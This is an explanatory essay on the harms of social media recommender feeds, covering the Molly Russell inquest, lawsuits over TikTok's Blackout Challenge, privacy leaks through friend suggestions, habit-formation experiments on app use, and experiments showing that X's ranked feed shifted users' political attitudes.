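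Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. In her last six months she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 items on Instagram, of which about 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. At the inquest in September 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He found that the content had probably contributed to her death in a more than minimal way, and that the platforms' algorithms had sometimes led to binges of such material, some of which she had not asked for.

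Walker's finding about cause carries more weight than a claim in a lawsuit because it came from a public official who had heard evidence from the companies. But an inquest can't decide whether anyone is liable. Walker did not estimate Russell's chance of surviving without the content, and the count of 2,100 items doesn't separate what the recommender chose from what she found herself. One case also can't show how often such content contributes to a death.

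### A death after a recommended challenge

Videos known as challenges encourage viewers to copy them and post the result. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after attempting the "Blackout Challenge", a dangerous stunt that other users had posted on TikTok. If a recommendation caused her death, the harm it did is irreversible. Her mother, Tawainna Anderson, is suing TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance. No court ruling described here settles whether a recommendation was the cause.

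In *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024), the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, treated the complaint's factual allegations as true, as courts must when a defendant asks them to dismiss a case before the evidence has been tested. Anderson alleges that TikTok knew about the Blackout Challenge and that its algorithm put at least one video of it on her daughter's For You page, the app's recommended feed. One of the judges, writing separately, also cites the complaint's allegation that TikTok knew several children had already died.

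The Third Circuit had to decide whether the claims were barred by Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. The lower court had dismissed the case on that ground. The Third Circuit reversed because it considered TikTok's recommendations the company's own expression, which Section 230 doesn't protect. The decision let the claims about recommendation continue but did not establish that they were true.

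In June 2025, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* moved the case to California, where one federal judge is handling pretrial work for thousands of lawsuits against social media companies. Anderson objected that her claims, unlike those in the other cases, don't depend on addiction, and that the California judge had already used Section 230 to dismiss claims about algorithms that choose what to show. The panel found enough overlap to justify the transfer and noted that the judge could send her case back.

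In August 2026, another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, dismissed TikTok and Meta's attempt to appeal early in the wider litigation (*People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2026). It held that Section 230 is a defense against liability and does not give companies a right to avoid being sued, so they must wait for a final judgment before appealing on this ground. The court did not decide whether any platform had injured anyone.

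ABC News' *Social media companies sued over deaths of four teens* (2026) reports that the parents of four teenagers who died by suicide have sued Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Their claims are also allegations.

### When other people learn something private

A recommender can also reveal information about a user to someone else. The user may then have nothing to forget or correct, because the information is true and the lasting effect is that the other person knows it.

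Kashmir Hill's article *Facebook recommended that this psychiatrist's patients friend each other* (2016) describes a psychiatrist who learned that Facebook's "People You May Know" feature was suggesting her patients to one another. A patient who recognized a face from the waiting room could then learn the name of someone else who was seeing a psychiatrist, even though neither of them had posted anything about treatment.

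A single notice in a feed can also disclose a secret. Geoffrey Fowler's *When the Most Personal Secrets Get Outed on Facebook* (2012) describes Bobbi Duncan, a student in Texas who had used her privacy settings to hide her sexuality from her father. When the head of a queer chorus added her to its Facebook group, Facebook told her friends on the site that she had joined, and her father saw the notice. He would still have known even if Duncan had left the group or Facebook had removed the notice.

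Each additional person who learns a secret makes it harder to contain. Suppose 20 people see a revealing suggestion, and each has a 5% chance of telling somebody else, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the secret is more likely than not to spread further. Even if the platform asks all 20 to keep quiet, it can't check whether they have.

How long a disclosure matters also depends on what it reveals. Someone's location at nine this evening is usually useless by tomorrow, though a violent former partner who sees it tonight could use it to find them. A home address stays useful until the person moves, which is expensive but possible. Sexuality or a chronic illness may remain sensitive for decades, and moving doesn't help if relatives know. If the person later chooses to tell everyone, the information is no longer a secret, but they have still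 lost the chance to decide who heard it first.

### What the recommender adds

One objection is that people come across distressing or dangerous material even without recommenders. Goldman (2024), in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, points out that the Blackout Challenge is older than both TikTok and the internet, and argues that courts do no justice by holding the wrong party liable. US health officials counted 82 probable deaths among people aged 6 to 19 from games of this kind between 1995 and 2007, before TikTok existed. Children therefore face some risk of such deaths even without a recommender.

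The recommender is responsible only for what it adds to that baseline. It can increase how much of the material someone sees. Suppose each viewing adds one unit to an effect with a half-life of four days, like that of the presidential advertisements. With one viewing a week, the effect just after each viewing levels off at about 1.4 units, compared with about 6.3 for one viewing a day. The real difference is probably smaller, because repeated viewings tend to add less each time, but a feed can still maintain an effect that would fade after a chance encounter. Hill and colleagues make the same point about political messages, whose short-term effects can last as long as the messages keep coming.

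Someone who puts down a disturbing book may not meet the subject again for months, but a feed can also offer more of the same within seconds, on the evening when the person is least able to look away, because its ranking model responds to what they have just watched. The binges that Walker described in the Russell case are an example. The recommender can produce this pattern without any information about the user's mood, since it may only have learned that people who finish one such clip often finish another.

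The Third Circuit noted that if Nylah Anderson had searched for the challenge, TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's videos than a promoter of them. A ten-year-old who has never heard of a challenge can't search for it, but a recommender can show it to her if the model predicts that she will watch.

*Does TikTok Contribute to Eating Disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) compared more than a million videos that TikTok showed over a month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. The feeds of people with eating disorders contained 335% more dieting videos and 4,343% more videos that promoted eating disorders, or about 44 times as many. This material was therefore concentrated among the people it was most likely to harm, which an average over all users would hide. The study can't show that the feed made anyone ill, because some of the difference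 may reflect what these users chose to watch.

The objection is weakest for disclosure. A determined stranger might have found out who the psychiatrist's patients were, but the patients weren't looking, and most of them would probably never have learned one another's names without the suggestions.

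## Habits of use

In the fasting example, the viewer's late bedtime outlasts the deleted clip because late viewing has become a habit. Economists call it habit formation when using something now makes a person use it more later. The reverse also holds, so someone who cuts down this month should find it easier to use less next month.

People have a self-control problem when they use more of something than they would have chosen in advance. A viewer may decide at dinner to stop at eleven and still be watching at half past twelve. Someone who reads the same news site at breakfast every day has a habit but may not want to change it, while someone who breaks a resolution by staying up once to finish a series has not formed a habit. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief, follows other economists in using "addiction" to mean habit formation and self-control problems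 together.

People watch for longer when they enjoy a feature as well as when they are addicted to it, so a platform can't tell the two apart from viewing times alone. The brief calls a feature engaging if users, choosing beforehand, would happily allow themselves more of it tomorrow, and addictive if they would rather restrict it.

Addiction is more serious than a habit. Clinicians look for a person who keeps doing something despite harmful consequences and has difficulty controlling it. The DSM-5, the main American manual for diagnosing mental disorders, recognizes gambling disorder as a behavioral addiction but does not recognize social media addiction.

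### How past use raises present use

In an earlier paper, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, represent a habit as a stock that use builds up and time runs down. A simplified version needs two equations:

new stock = ρ × (old stock + use)

use = a + λ × stock

Here ρ is the carry-over rate of the stock, and λ is the amount by which each unit of stock raises use. The term a is how much the person would use the app without a habit, including any use caused by temptation. The estimates from the experiment are about 0.299 per three weeks for ρ and about 1.15 for λ.

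Suppose a run of good clips leads someone to watch 10 extra minutes a day for three weeks. This leaves 0.299 × 10 = 2.99 extra units in the stock, which raise use over the next three weeks by 1.15 × 2.99, or 3.4 minutes a day. Those 3.4 minutes also enter the stock, so the extra stock falls only to 0.299 × (2.99 + 3.44) = 1.92, and use is still 2.2 minutes a day higher in the three weeks after that.

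On its own, the habit stock would shrink by 70% every three weeks, but the extra use it causes adds to it, so the effect on use shrinks by only 36%. The share of the effect that carries over is ρ(1 + λ) = 0.64. If this share reached 1, a temporary push would raise use permanently. With λ at 1.15, that would require a ρ of about 0.47, but the estimated ρ is about 0.3, which implies that the habit fades.

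### Paying people to use their phones less

The experiment ran from March to July 2020. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that did not mention phones or social media. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up an average of 153 minutes a day at the start.

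A random quarter of participants learned that they would earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, up to $150, during a three-week period that began three weeks later. The table compares their use with that of people who received no such offer.

| Three-week period | Difference in daily use |
|---|---|
| After the announcement, before payment | 5 minutes less |
| During payment | 56 minutes less (39%) |
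| Weeks 1 to 3 after payment | 19 minutes less |
| Weeks 4 to 6 after payment | 12 minutes less (8%) |

The fall from 19 to 12 minutes after payment ended is the better guide to how fast the habit faded, and gives a half-life of about 4.5 weeks. The earlier figure of 56 minutes includes people's direct response to the money, which ended when the money did. Assuming a constant rate of decline from 56 to 12 minutes over six weeks gives a half-life of 6 × ln(0.5) / ln(12/56), or about 2.7 weeks, but a single rate doesn't fit because the effect fell by 66% in the first step and 37% in the second. With a half-life of 4.5 weeks, the difference would drop below one minute a day within six months, but two measurements after payment are too few to check whether the pace held.

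Participants predicted that the payment would have a lasting effect on their use, and if anything they overestimated it. Yet they hardly cut down in the weeks before the payment period, even though doing so would have made it easier to earn more. The reduction was only 12% of what the model predicts for people who take full account of their habits. Because these participants already knew that feeds are habit-forming, a warning about it may change little.

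### Limits that people set for themselves

To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and most people who reached a limit had to wait up to 20 minutes for more time or could not extend it at all. Nobody paid them to use the tool, but 89% set limits that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the final three weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

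The limits cut use of the six kinds of app by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. About half of that time went to other apps on the same phone.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, almost twice the reduction they observed. The estimate is larger because their model accounts for habit. In the first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24 minutes a day. If temptation disappeared for good, lower use would weaken the habit, which would lower use further, and so on. With the estimated values, the total reduction would level off at 1.96 times the initial one, or 48 of the original 153 minutes a day.

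The data do not show this growth. The model predicts that the limits' effect would grow as the habit weakened, but it declined slightly over the 12 weeks. The researchers suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the tool, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices. The 16% is an observed effect, but much of the 31% depends on a process that the experiment did not detect in this group. Other assumptions could make the 31% too low. The main estimate assumes that the limits removed all temptation, and most of the alternatives the researchers tried gave a higher figure.

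The effect also varies widely around the average. According to the 2026 brief, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

None of these figures isolates the recommender's effect. The total included time in a web browser and time spent reading posts from friends, and TikTok was not among the apps. Part of the lasting effect may also come from changes outside the person. The researchers note that friendships on an app can lapse when someone neglects them, which would give that person less reason to return. The recommender can also change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) attributes weeks of extra viewing after a sleep-reminder campaign to what the recommender learned from users' responses.

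### Whether such a habit is irreversible

In the payment experiment, three weeks of payment lowered people's use, but it then climbed back toward its old, higher level because the apps were still on their phones. This result can be read in two ways. One is that the habit is reversible, because the effect of a temporary change fades within months and the estimates show no sign of a lasting effect. The other is that the habit tends to return, because the effect that faded was the reduction in use.

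The model can represent both. For someone whose use has settled at the average of 153 minutes a day, the estimated values attribute 75 minutes to habit. The remaining 78 are what the apps would attract from a person with no habit. If this person gives up all six kinds of app for nine weeks, the stock of habit falls to 0.299³, or about 3%, of its former size. The model predicts that they will then use the apps for 80 minutes a day in the first three weeks after the break, and for 106, 123 and 134 minutes a day in the next three such periods, as ordinary use builds a new habit. This extrapolates well beyond the experiment, which cut use by about two-fifths for only three weeks.

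Whether the habit counts as irreversible depends on how one tries to reverse it. A nine-week break is enough to undo the habit, but keeping use low afterwards takes a lasting change in the feed or in the person's access to it, such as a time limit that stays in place.

At 48 minutes a day, use that people would not have chosen in advance adds up to 292 hours a year. People cannot get that time back, even if they break the habit.

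### What happened after other breaks

Aridor (2022), in *Drivers of Digital Attention*, temporarily blocked Instagram or YouTube on participants' phones. After the block ended, people who had lost Instagram used it less than they had before, which is consistent with the payment experiment.

*Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem* (Maerevoet, Van de Casteele and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial at Ghent University, whose results seem at first to conflict with this. The researchers asked 35 students to limit their social media use to 30 minutes a day for two weeks, while 32 others carried on as usual. Phone settings closed the apps at the limit. The restricted students' use fell from 84 minutes a day to 20, then rose to 80 in the two weeks after the restriction ended. The researchers concluded that use had recovered completely.

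The conclusion that the effect had vanished depends on comparing the students with their own past. Over the same six weeks, use in the unrestricted group rose from 80 minutes a day to 103. If the restricted students' use would otherwise have risen in the same way, they were using social media for about 27 minutes a day less than they would have without the restriction, which means over a third of the effect remained. This estimate is very uncertain because it comes from 67 students whose habits differed widely.

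The largest deactivation trial provides more evidence about mood than about habit. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid a random group of users to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election and compared them with people who left for one week. The Facebook trial had 19,857 participants and the Instagram trial had 15,585. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations (SD) for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. The Facebook improvement would move a typical user from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested, although the improvement among women aged 18 to 24 was 0.111 SD.

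People who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. If the habit is picking up the phone and scrolling, leaving one platform may do little to weaken it. The trial's main results don't show how much people used Facebook or Instagram after their accounts came back, so they don't establish whether leaving weakened the habit.

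The other trials also found small benefits or none. In the payment experiment, well-being rose by 0.09 SD, mostly because people could concentrate better, but happiness, anxiety and depression did not clearly change. The Ghent trial found no benefit for mood, sleep or self-esteem, either during the restriction or afterwards, but it was too small to detect effects of the size seen in the deactivation trial.

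Short video has grown greatly since 2020, and recent experiments on it mostly test ways to interrupt a session. *Seeing Your Mindless Face* (2026) had 84 people watch YouTube Shorts in a laboratory for up to 30 minutes, which is too short to observe a habit forming or fading. In *Can't Stop* (2026), Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues followed 104 people for seven days and interrupted them after 15 minutes of continuous scrolling. A pop-up stopped people sooner than gradually blurring the picture or making the phone vibrate, but it quickly became less effective on people who did not stop at once. Because the interruptions were in place on all seven days, the study does not show how people behave without them.

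*Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* reports that 295 young people who took a week off social media cut their use from 1.9 hours a day to 0.5. During that week, 68% of them still used Instagram. The study compares the week off with the two weeks before it, so it shows that young people can cut down but not whether the reduction lasts.

### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Lawyers and regulators, as well as psychologists, now use the word "addiction". In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms. One argument for the term is that compulsive users of social media can lose control, feel something like withdrawal and carry on despite harm, as people with recognized addictions do. The payment experiment supports these reports with measured behavior. Use stayed lower after the payments stopped, as one would expect of a habit, and most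 people who received the limit tool used it to restrict themselves. In a survey at the start of the experiment, 41% of participants said they often or always experienced at least one sign of relapse, withdrawal or conflict with the rest of their lives.

*The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), a Techdirt opinion article that opposes the verdicts, quotes the clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi on the case against the term "social media addiction". Critics object that the research relies on self-reports, that other researchers have not replicated its findings, and that many heavy users show no clinical impairment unless they already had other problems. Nesi thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop despite serious impairment, and the wrong one for the vast majority. She also thinks using the word narrowly makes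 it easier to hold platforms accountable, because calling average use an addiction shifts attention from a product's design to the diagnosis of individuals.

The survey in the payment experiment gives the critics some support, because most adults would meet its test, and such a test can't identify people who need treatment. In the survey, 84% of participants reported often or always having at least one sign of moderate addiction, most commonly checking the phone on waking.

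The economists' definition, however, does not require impairment. A person can have a habit, use an app more than they planned, and still be better off with it. The 2026 brief puts the loss from self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year across American users. It also cites estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year in value beyond what they pay.

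Neither definition specifies how long the condition lasts. The 4.5-week half-life is an average across volunteers who were not selected for impairment, so it may be much too short for the few people Nesi describes.

### Whether habits formed in adolescence last longer

The payment experiment included nobody under 18. Its main effects were similar among participants under 30, but their average age was 24, so this is weak evidence about 13-year-olds. Allcott and colleagues suggest in the 2026 brief that adolescents may form habits more easily and be less aware of their self-control problems, while their thinking and emotions are still developing. However, teenagers' routines change a great deal when they leave school, which may break old habits.

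Some studies of school programs have followed adolescents for longer than the adult trials did. The review *Impact of health education on internet addiction* includes a randomized trial of 384 pupils aged about 13. Four months after a single 90-minute session on screen use, pupils who attended reported spending less time online than those who did not. *Digital media balance and mental health* followed 122 seventh-graders for a year after a school program and found 31% fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety than at the start, and less multitasking while studying. It had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from the pupils being a year older. Both results concern how long the benefits of teaching last, which may differ from how long a habit lasts without teaching.

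*Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health* describes a planned randomized trial in which groups of young friends will cut their screen use for four weeks and answer another questionnaire four weeks later. Because friends will cut down together, the trial should make it easier to see how reduced use affects a whole group. But a single follow-up at four weeks can't distinguish a habit that takes months to fade from one that takes years.

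Even a modest difference between adolescents and adults could matter. If ρ were 0.4 per three weeks instead of 0.3, with λ unchanged, the half-life of an effect on use would rise from just under 5 weeks to about 14. After a year, 7% of the effect would remain instead of almost nothing. Researchers can't ethically assign children to years of heavy use to test for such a difference, and they can learn little about how the habit first formed from trials in which people give up a feed. But they could repeat the payment experiment with teenagers and keep recording their use for a year or more after the payments stop.

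## Switching a feed on and switching it off

Most experiments on habits took something away from people who already used social media. Researchers have often tested the political effects of recommenders in the same way, by replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. If opinions stay the same after the switch, the ranked feed may still have changed them earlier, because a lasting effect would remain after the feed was removed.

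*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, which moved a sample of consenting users from ranked feeds to chronological ones. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. But over three months, the change had no significant effect on their political knowledge, how polarized their views were, or how much they disliked the opposing party and its supporters (affective polarization).

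The experiment compared people who kept the ranked feed with people who had just lost it. Both groups had used it before, so any permanent effect was present in both and would not appear as a difference between them. If the viewer in the fasting example switches to a chronological feed, they still remember the advice and follow the four accounts. An experiment on a thousand such viewers could find that switching had no effect on how they ate, even if the clips had started the fasting.

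Suppose years with a ranked feed have shifted users' opinions by an amount E, which fades at a weekly carry-over rate of ρ without it. After t weeks, people who switched retain E × ρ^t, while people who kept the ranked feed still have the full shift. The experiment measures only the difference:

measured effect of switching off = E × (1 − ρ^t)

If E is 0.12 SD and the experiment lasts 12 weeks, the measured effect is 0.086 SD when ρ is 0.9, but only 0.014 SD when ρ is 0.99. Researchers would need more than 80,000 people in each group to detect the smaller effect reliably.

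### Joining, quitting and changing everyone's feed

The same problem arises in research on teenagers' mental health, where some researchers cite trials in which quitting social media had small benefits as evidence that it has done little harm. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, replies that these trials measure something else, because they test quitting rather than joining, last weeks rather than years, and change one person's behavior while everyone else keeps using social media.

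Felton imagines two 16-year-olds. Alice has used social media for two years and constantly compares herself with other people. Three weeks away may barely weaken that habit. Bill has never used social media, but three weeks of heavy use might give him the same habit. A trial of joining needs people like Bill and a trial of quitting needs people like Alice, so researchers can't assume that the two effects are equal and opposite.

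To learn what two years of use did to Alice, researchers would have to compare two years of use with none. A typical trial instead has some two-year users stop for three weeks while others continue, so the two groups' histories differ only in those three weeks.

To explain why scale matters, Felton describes a cramped building full of smokers. If one resident quits, the neighbors' smoke still does damage, so the quitter gains less than if everyone had stopped. The same reasoning applies to feeds. Write Y(own feed, others' feeds) for a person's opinion. Switching off the ranked feed for that person alone changes it by

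Y(off, on) − Y(on, on)

and switching it off for everyone changes it by

Y(off, off) − Y(on, on)

Suppose ranked feeds move someone's opinion by 3 units through their own feed and by 5 more through what friends repeat and what newspapers print. If none of this lasts, a trial on individuals would measure an effect of 3, while changing everyone's feed would move opinion by 8. Trials that assign whole groups can capture some of the difference. Felton cites one by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani that found suggestive evidence of larger effects per person when more of the group quits, although only about a third of the other group members complied.

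A simulation gives some idea of what changing everyone's feed might do. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022, then simulated replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one for part or all of the population. When everybody switched, users spread their retweets over more politicians and outlets, and the audiences of different groups of these accounts overlapped more. This happened in every month of the simulation.

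The model doesn't include opinions and treats what politicians and outlets post as fixed, so it can't show whether anyone would change their mind or whether posters would adapt. It also reproduced the real separation between audiences only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.61.

### Testing both directions on X

In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to test what happens when people switch in either direction. They worked without X's cooperation and recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023. At the start, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one.

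The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among all 4,965, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed, and roughly half of them had switched the ranked feed on. The other 3,759 had started on the ranked feed, and roughly half of them had switched it off. The table compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

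| Outcome | Effect of switching the ranked feed on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD |
| Belief that criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
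| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |

Switching the feed off had no statistically significant effect. Switching it on had a significant effect on everything in the table except partisanship and affective polarization. The combined index of policy and news attitudes moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), which would take a typical user from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. In Dolan (2026), *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, calls such effects small by the usual conventions but points out that they emerged in just seven weeks.

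The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. The size and direction of the effect may be specific to X in the summer of 2023. The study measured opinions on current issues, not movement toward extremism.

An effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in another by chance, so the two estimates need a direct comparison. If switching off fully reversed the effect of switching on, the two effects would add up to zero. The estimates add up to 0.14 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.10, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance.

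Slow fading alone doesn't explain the asymmetry either. In the simple decay model, an effect that fades slowly also builds up slowly, so seven weeks on and seven weeks off should move opinions by the same amount in opposite directions. The asymmetry suggests that something builds up quickly and then hardly fades, or that people who started on one feed responded differently from those who started on the other.

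### Followed accounts as a lasting effect

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the lasting change is to the list of accounts a user follows. When someone switches to the chronological feed, X stops recommending new accounts there but still shows posts from accounts the user followed earlier.

Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The ranked feed had more conservative posts than the chronological feed (17.1% compared with 14.6%) and more posts by political activists (27.3% compared with 21.5%), but fewer posts by news organizations (11.3% compared with 26.7%).

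The researchers also collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched the ranked feed on followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. The share of conservative activists in their lists rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Switching the ranked feed off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

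To separate the effect of these follows from the effect of ranking, Gauthier and colleagues examined participants' chronological feeds at the end of the seven weeks. Posts by conservative accounts made up about 24% of the chronological feed for people who had switched the ranked feed on, compared with about 15% for people who had never switched, a difference of 9.0 percentage points, or 60%. The researchers had found no such difference before the experiment. Returning to the chronological feed would therefore not have restored the feed these users had before.

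The size of the 9.0-point increase is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and most of them had started on the ranked feed. The increase is also too large to come only from people who followed a conservative account for the first time. They were about 4% of users, so even if their feeds had become entirely conservative, the average would have risen by only about 4 points. Either people who already followed conservative accounts followed more of them, or the small sample exaggerates the change.

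The explanation also fits some experiments in which people left a platform altogether, losing the posts of followed accounts as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 trial in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. In another, before the 2020 election, leaving appeared to reduce net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the researchers' preset significance threshold.

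*Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* provides more direct evidence from two field experiments with 494 and 1,133 people. Researchers paid users of X to unfollow highly partisan influencers. The users' feelings toward the opposing party improved by 23.5% compared with the control group, and the effects lasted at least six months. So unfollowing accounts may reverse a change that switching feeds can't. However, the experiments measured feelings toward the opposing party, which the ranked feed did not change in seven weeks, so they don't show that unfollowing would reverse the shift in views on policy and news.

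### Whether the experiment showed persistence

Researchers studying X's ranked feed inferred that its effects persist by comparing people who switched it on with different people who switched it off. They did not ask anyone to switch it on and then off again. Nature Asia's press release *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) nevertheless announced that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed, and the introduction to T-invariant's *Social Networks*, an interview with the researcher Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, calls the shift irreversible.

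The raw results for the four groups show why the inference is attractive.

| Feed before | Feed during the experiment | Prioritized Republican issues | Found Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment | Followed a conservative account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological | Ranked | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
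| Ranked | Chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |
| Ranked | Ranked | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |

People who used only the chronological feed differ in their opinions from everyone else, whose opinions are similar. This pattern would be expected if using the ranked feed at any time had a lasting effect. But the researchers did not choose which feed people started on, so the same pattern could appear if users of the ranked feed had always held these opinions and the feed had never influenced them.

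The ranked feed was the default, so people on the chronological feed had actively chosen it. They were slightly older than people on the ranked feed, used X more often and relied on it more for serious news. They were also more likely to be white (82% versus 77%) and to have a college education (63% versus 56%).

Gauthier and colleagues checked whether these differences could explain the asymmetry. They reweighted the participants so that the chronological group had the same mix of social and demographic traits as the ranked group, and then did the reverse. The asymmetry remained. They also used the first survey to estimate how likely each person was to have started on the chronological feed. People with high and low estimates did not respond significantly differently, whichever feed they had actually started on.

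Both checks cover only measured traits. The researchers concede that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could lead someone to choose the chronological feed and also make them react differently to new content.

One version of this objection is that people who stay on the default feed barely respond to what they see. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against it. The researchers ran an experiment with 1,256 US users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign, using a browser extension that could reorder the "For you" feed as it loaded. A language model identified posts expressing hostility toward the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down for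 some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that a week with fewer of these posts made people feel 2.11 points warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and a week with more of them made people feel 2.48 points colder. Changing what a ranked feed shows can therefore affect its users, and here the effects were about equal in both directions. But this experiment changed specific posts and measured affective polarization, so it doesn't rule out differences in how the X participants formed opinions about policy.

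The researchers surveyed people the day after the re-ranking ended and did not test whether the change lasted. While using the altered feeds, people reported less anger and sadness when they saw fewer hostile posts, and more when they saw more of them. The final survey showed no significant difference in emotions, which suggests that those effects were brief. Guess and colleagues' results for Facebook and Instagram cover the three months of their study, so they don't show what happened after people got their ranked feeds back.

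Followed accounts could explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effect. Another possible explanation is that the chronological feed pushed opinions in opposite directions by showing people more untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less incivility. Facebook feeds also include posts from friends, many of whom users probably know from elsewhere, so the ranking may have influenced users' connections less than it did on X.

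Switching on the ranked feed also differed from joining the platform for the first time. Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, so some people who were on the chronological feed in 2023 may have used the ranked one before. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán notes that the study included only people who already used X often, so it can't show how the ranked feed affects new users.

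Zhuravskaya told T-invariant that the experiment was not designed to measure very long-term effects and that the researchers can't say how long the shift lasts. A rough lower limit can be calculated by accepting their explanation and assuming that people who started on the ranked feed had already moved by 0.12 SD. The estimate for switching off is compatible with a loss of at most about 0.03 SD in seven weeks. More than three-quarters of the shift would then remain, which implies a half-life of at least 19 weeks. By comparison, the effect of television advertisements in the 2000 presidential campaign halved in about four days. The difference would be easier to explain if the accounts people followed kept renewing the shift than if people only remembered what they had seen months earlier.

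### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment would switch the algorithmic feed on and then off again for the same people. It could start with users of the chronological feed and randomly assign them to four groups.

| Group | Weeks 1 to 7 | Weeks 8 to 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | Chronological feed | Chronological feed |
| On, then off | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
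| On, then off, with new follows removed | Ranked feed | Chronological feed, after unfollowing every account added since week 1 |
| Always on | Ranked feed | Ranked feed |

Researchers would survey everyone at the start, at the end of week 7 and several times afterwards. At each later survey, the share of the shift that remained would be

(on-then-off average − never-on average) ÷ (the same difference at week 7)

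If this share fell to zero within a month, the claim of persistence would be wrong for the population in the trial. If it stayed near 1, the shift would have lasted. A return to normal opinions only in the group that removed its new follows would then suggest that the followed accounts were sustaining the shift. If people in that group kept their changed opinions, the shift would no longer depend on those accounts.

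Such a trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, each group needs about 15.7 / d² people. Detecting the full effect of 0.12 SD would take about 1,100 people per group, and detecting it after it had fallen by half would take about 4,400. Four groups of that larger size would need more than 17,000 people. Adjusting for each person's opinions at the start could cut this roughly in half if those opinions predict later ones well. Because only about a quarter of participants in the X experiment started on the chronological feed, researchers would still have to contact tens of thousands of users.

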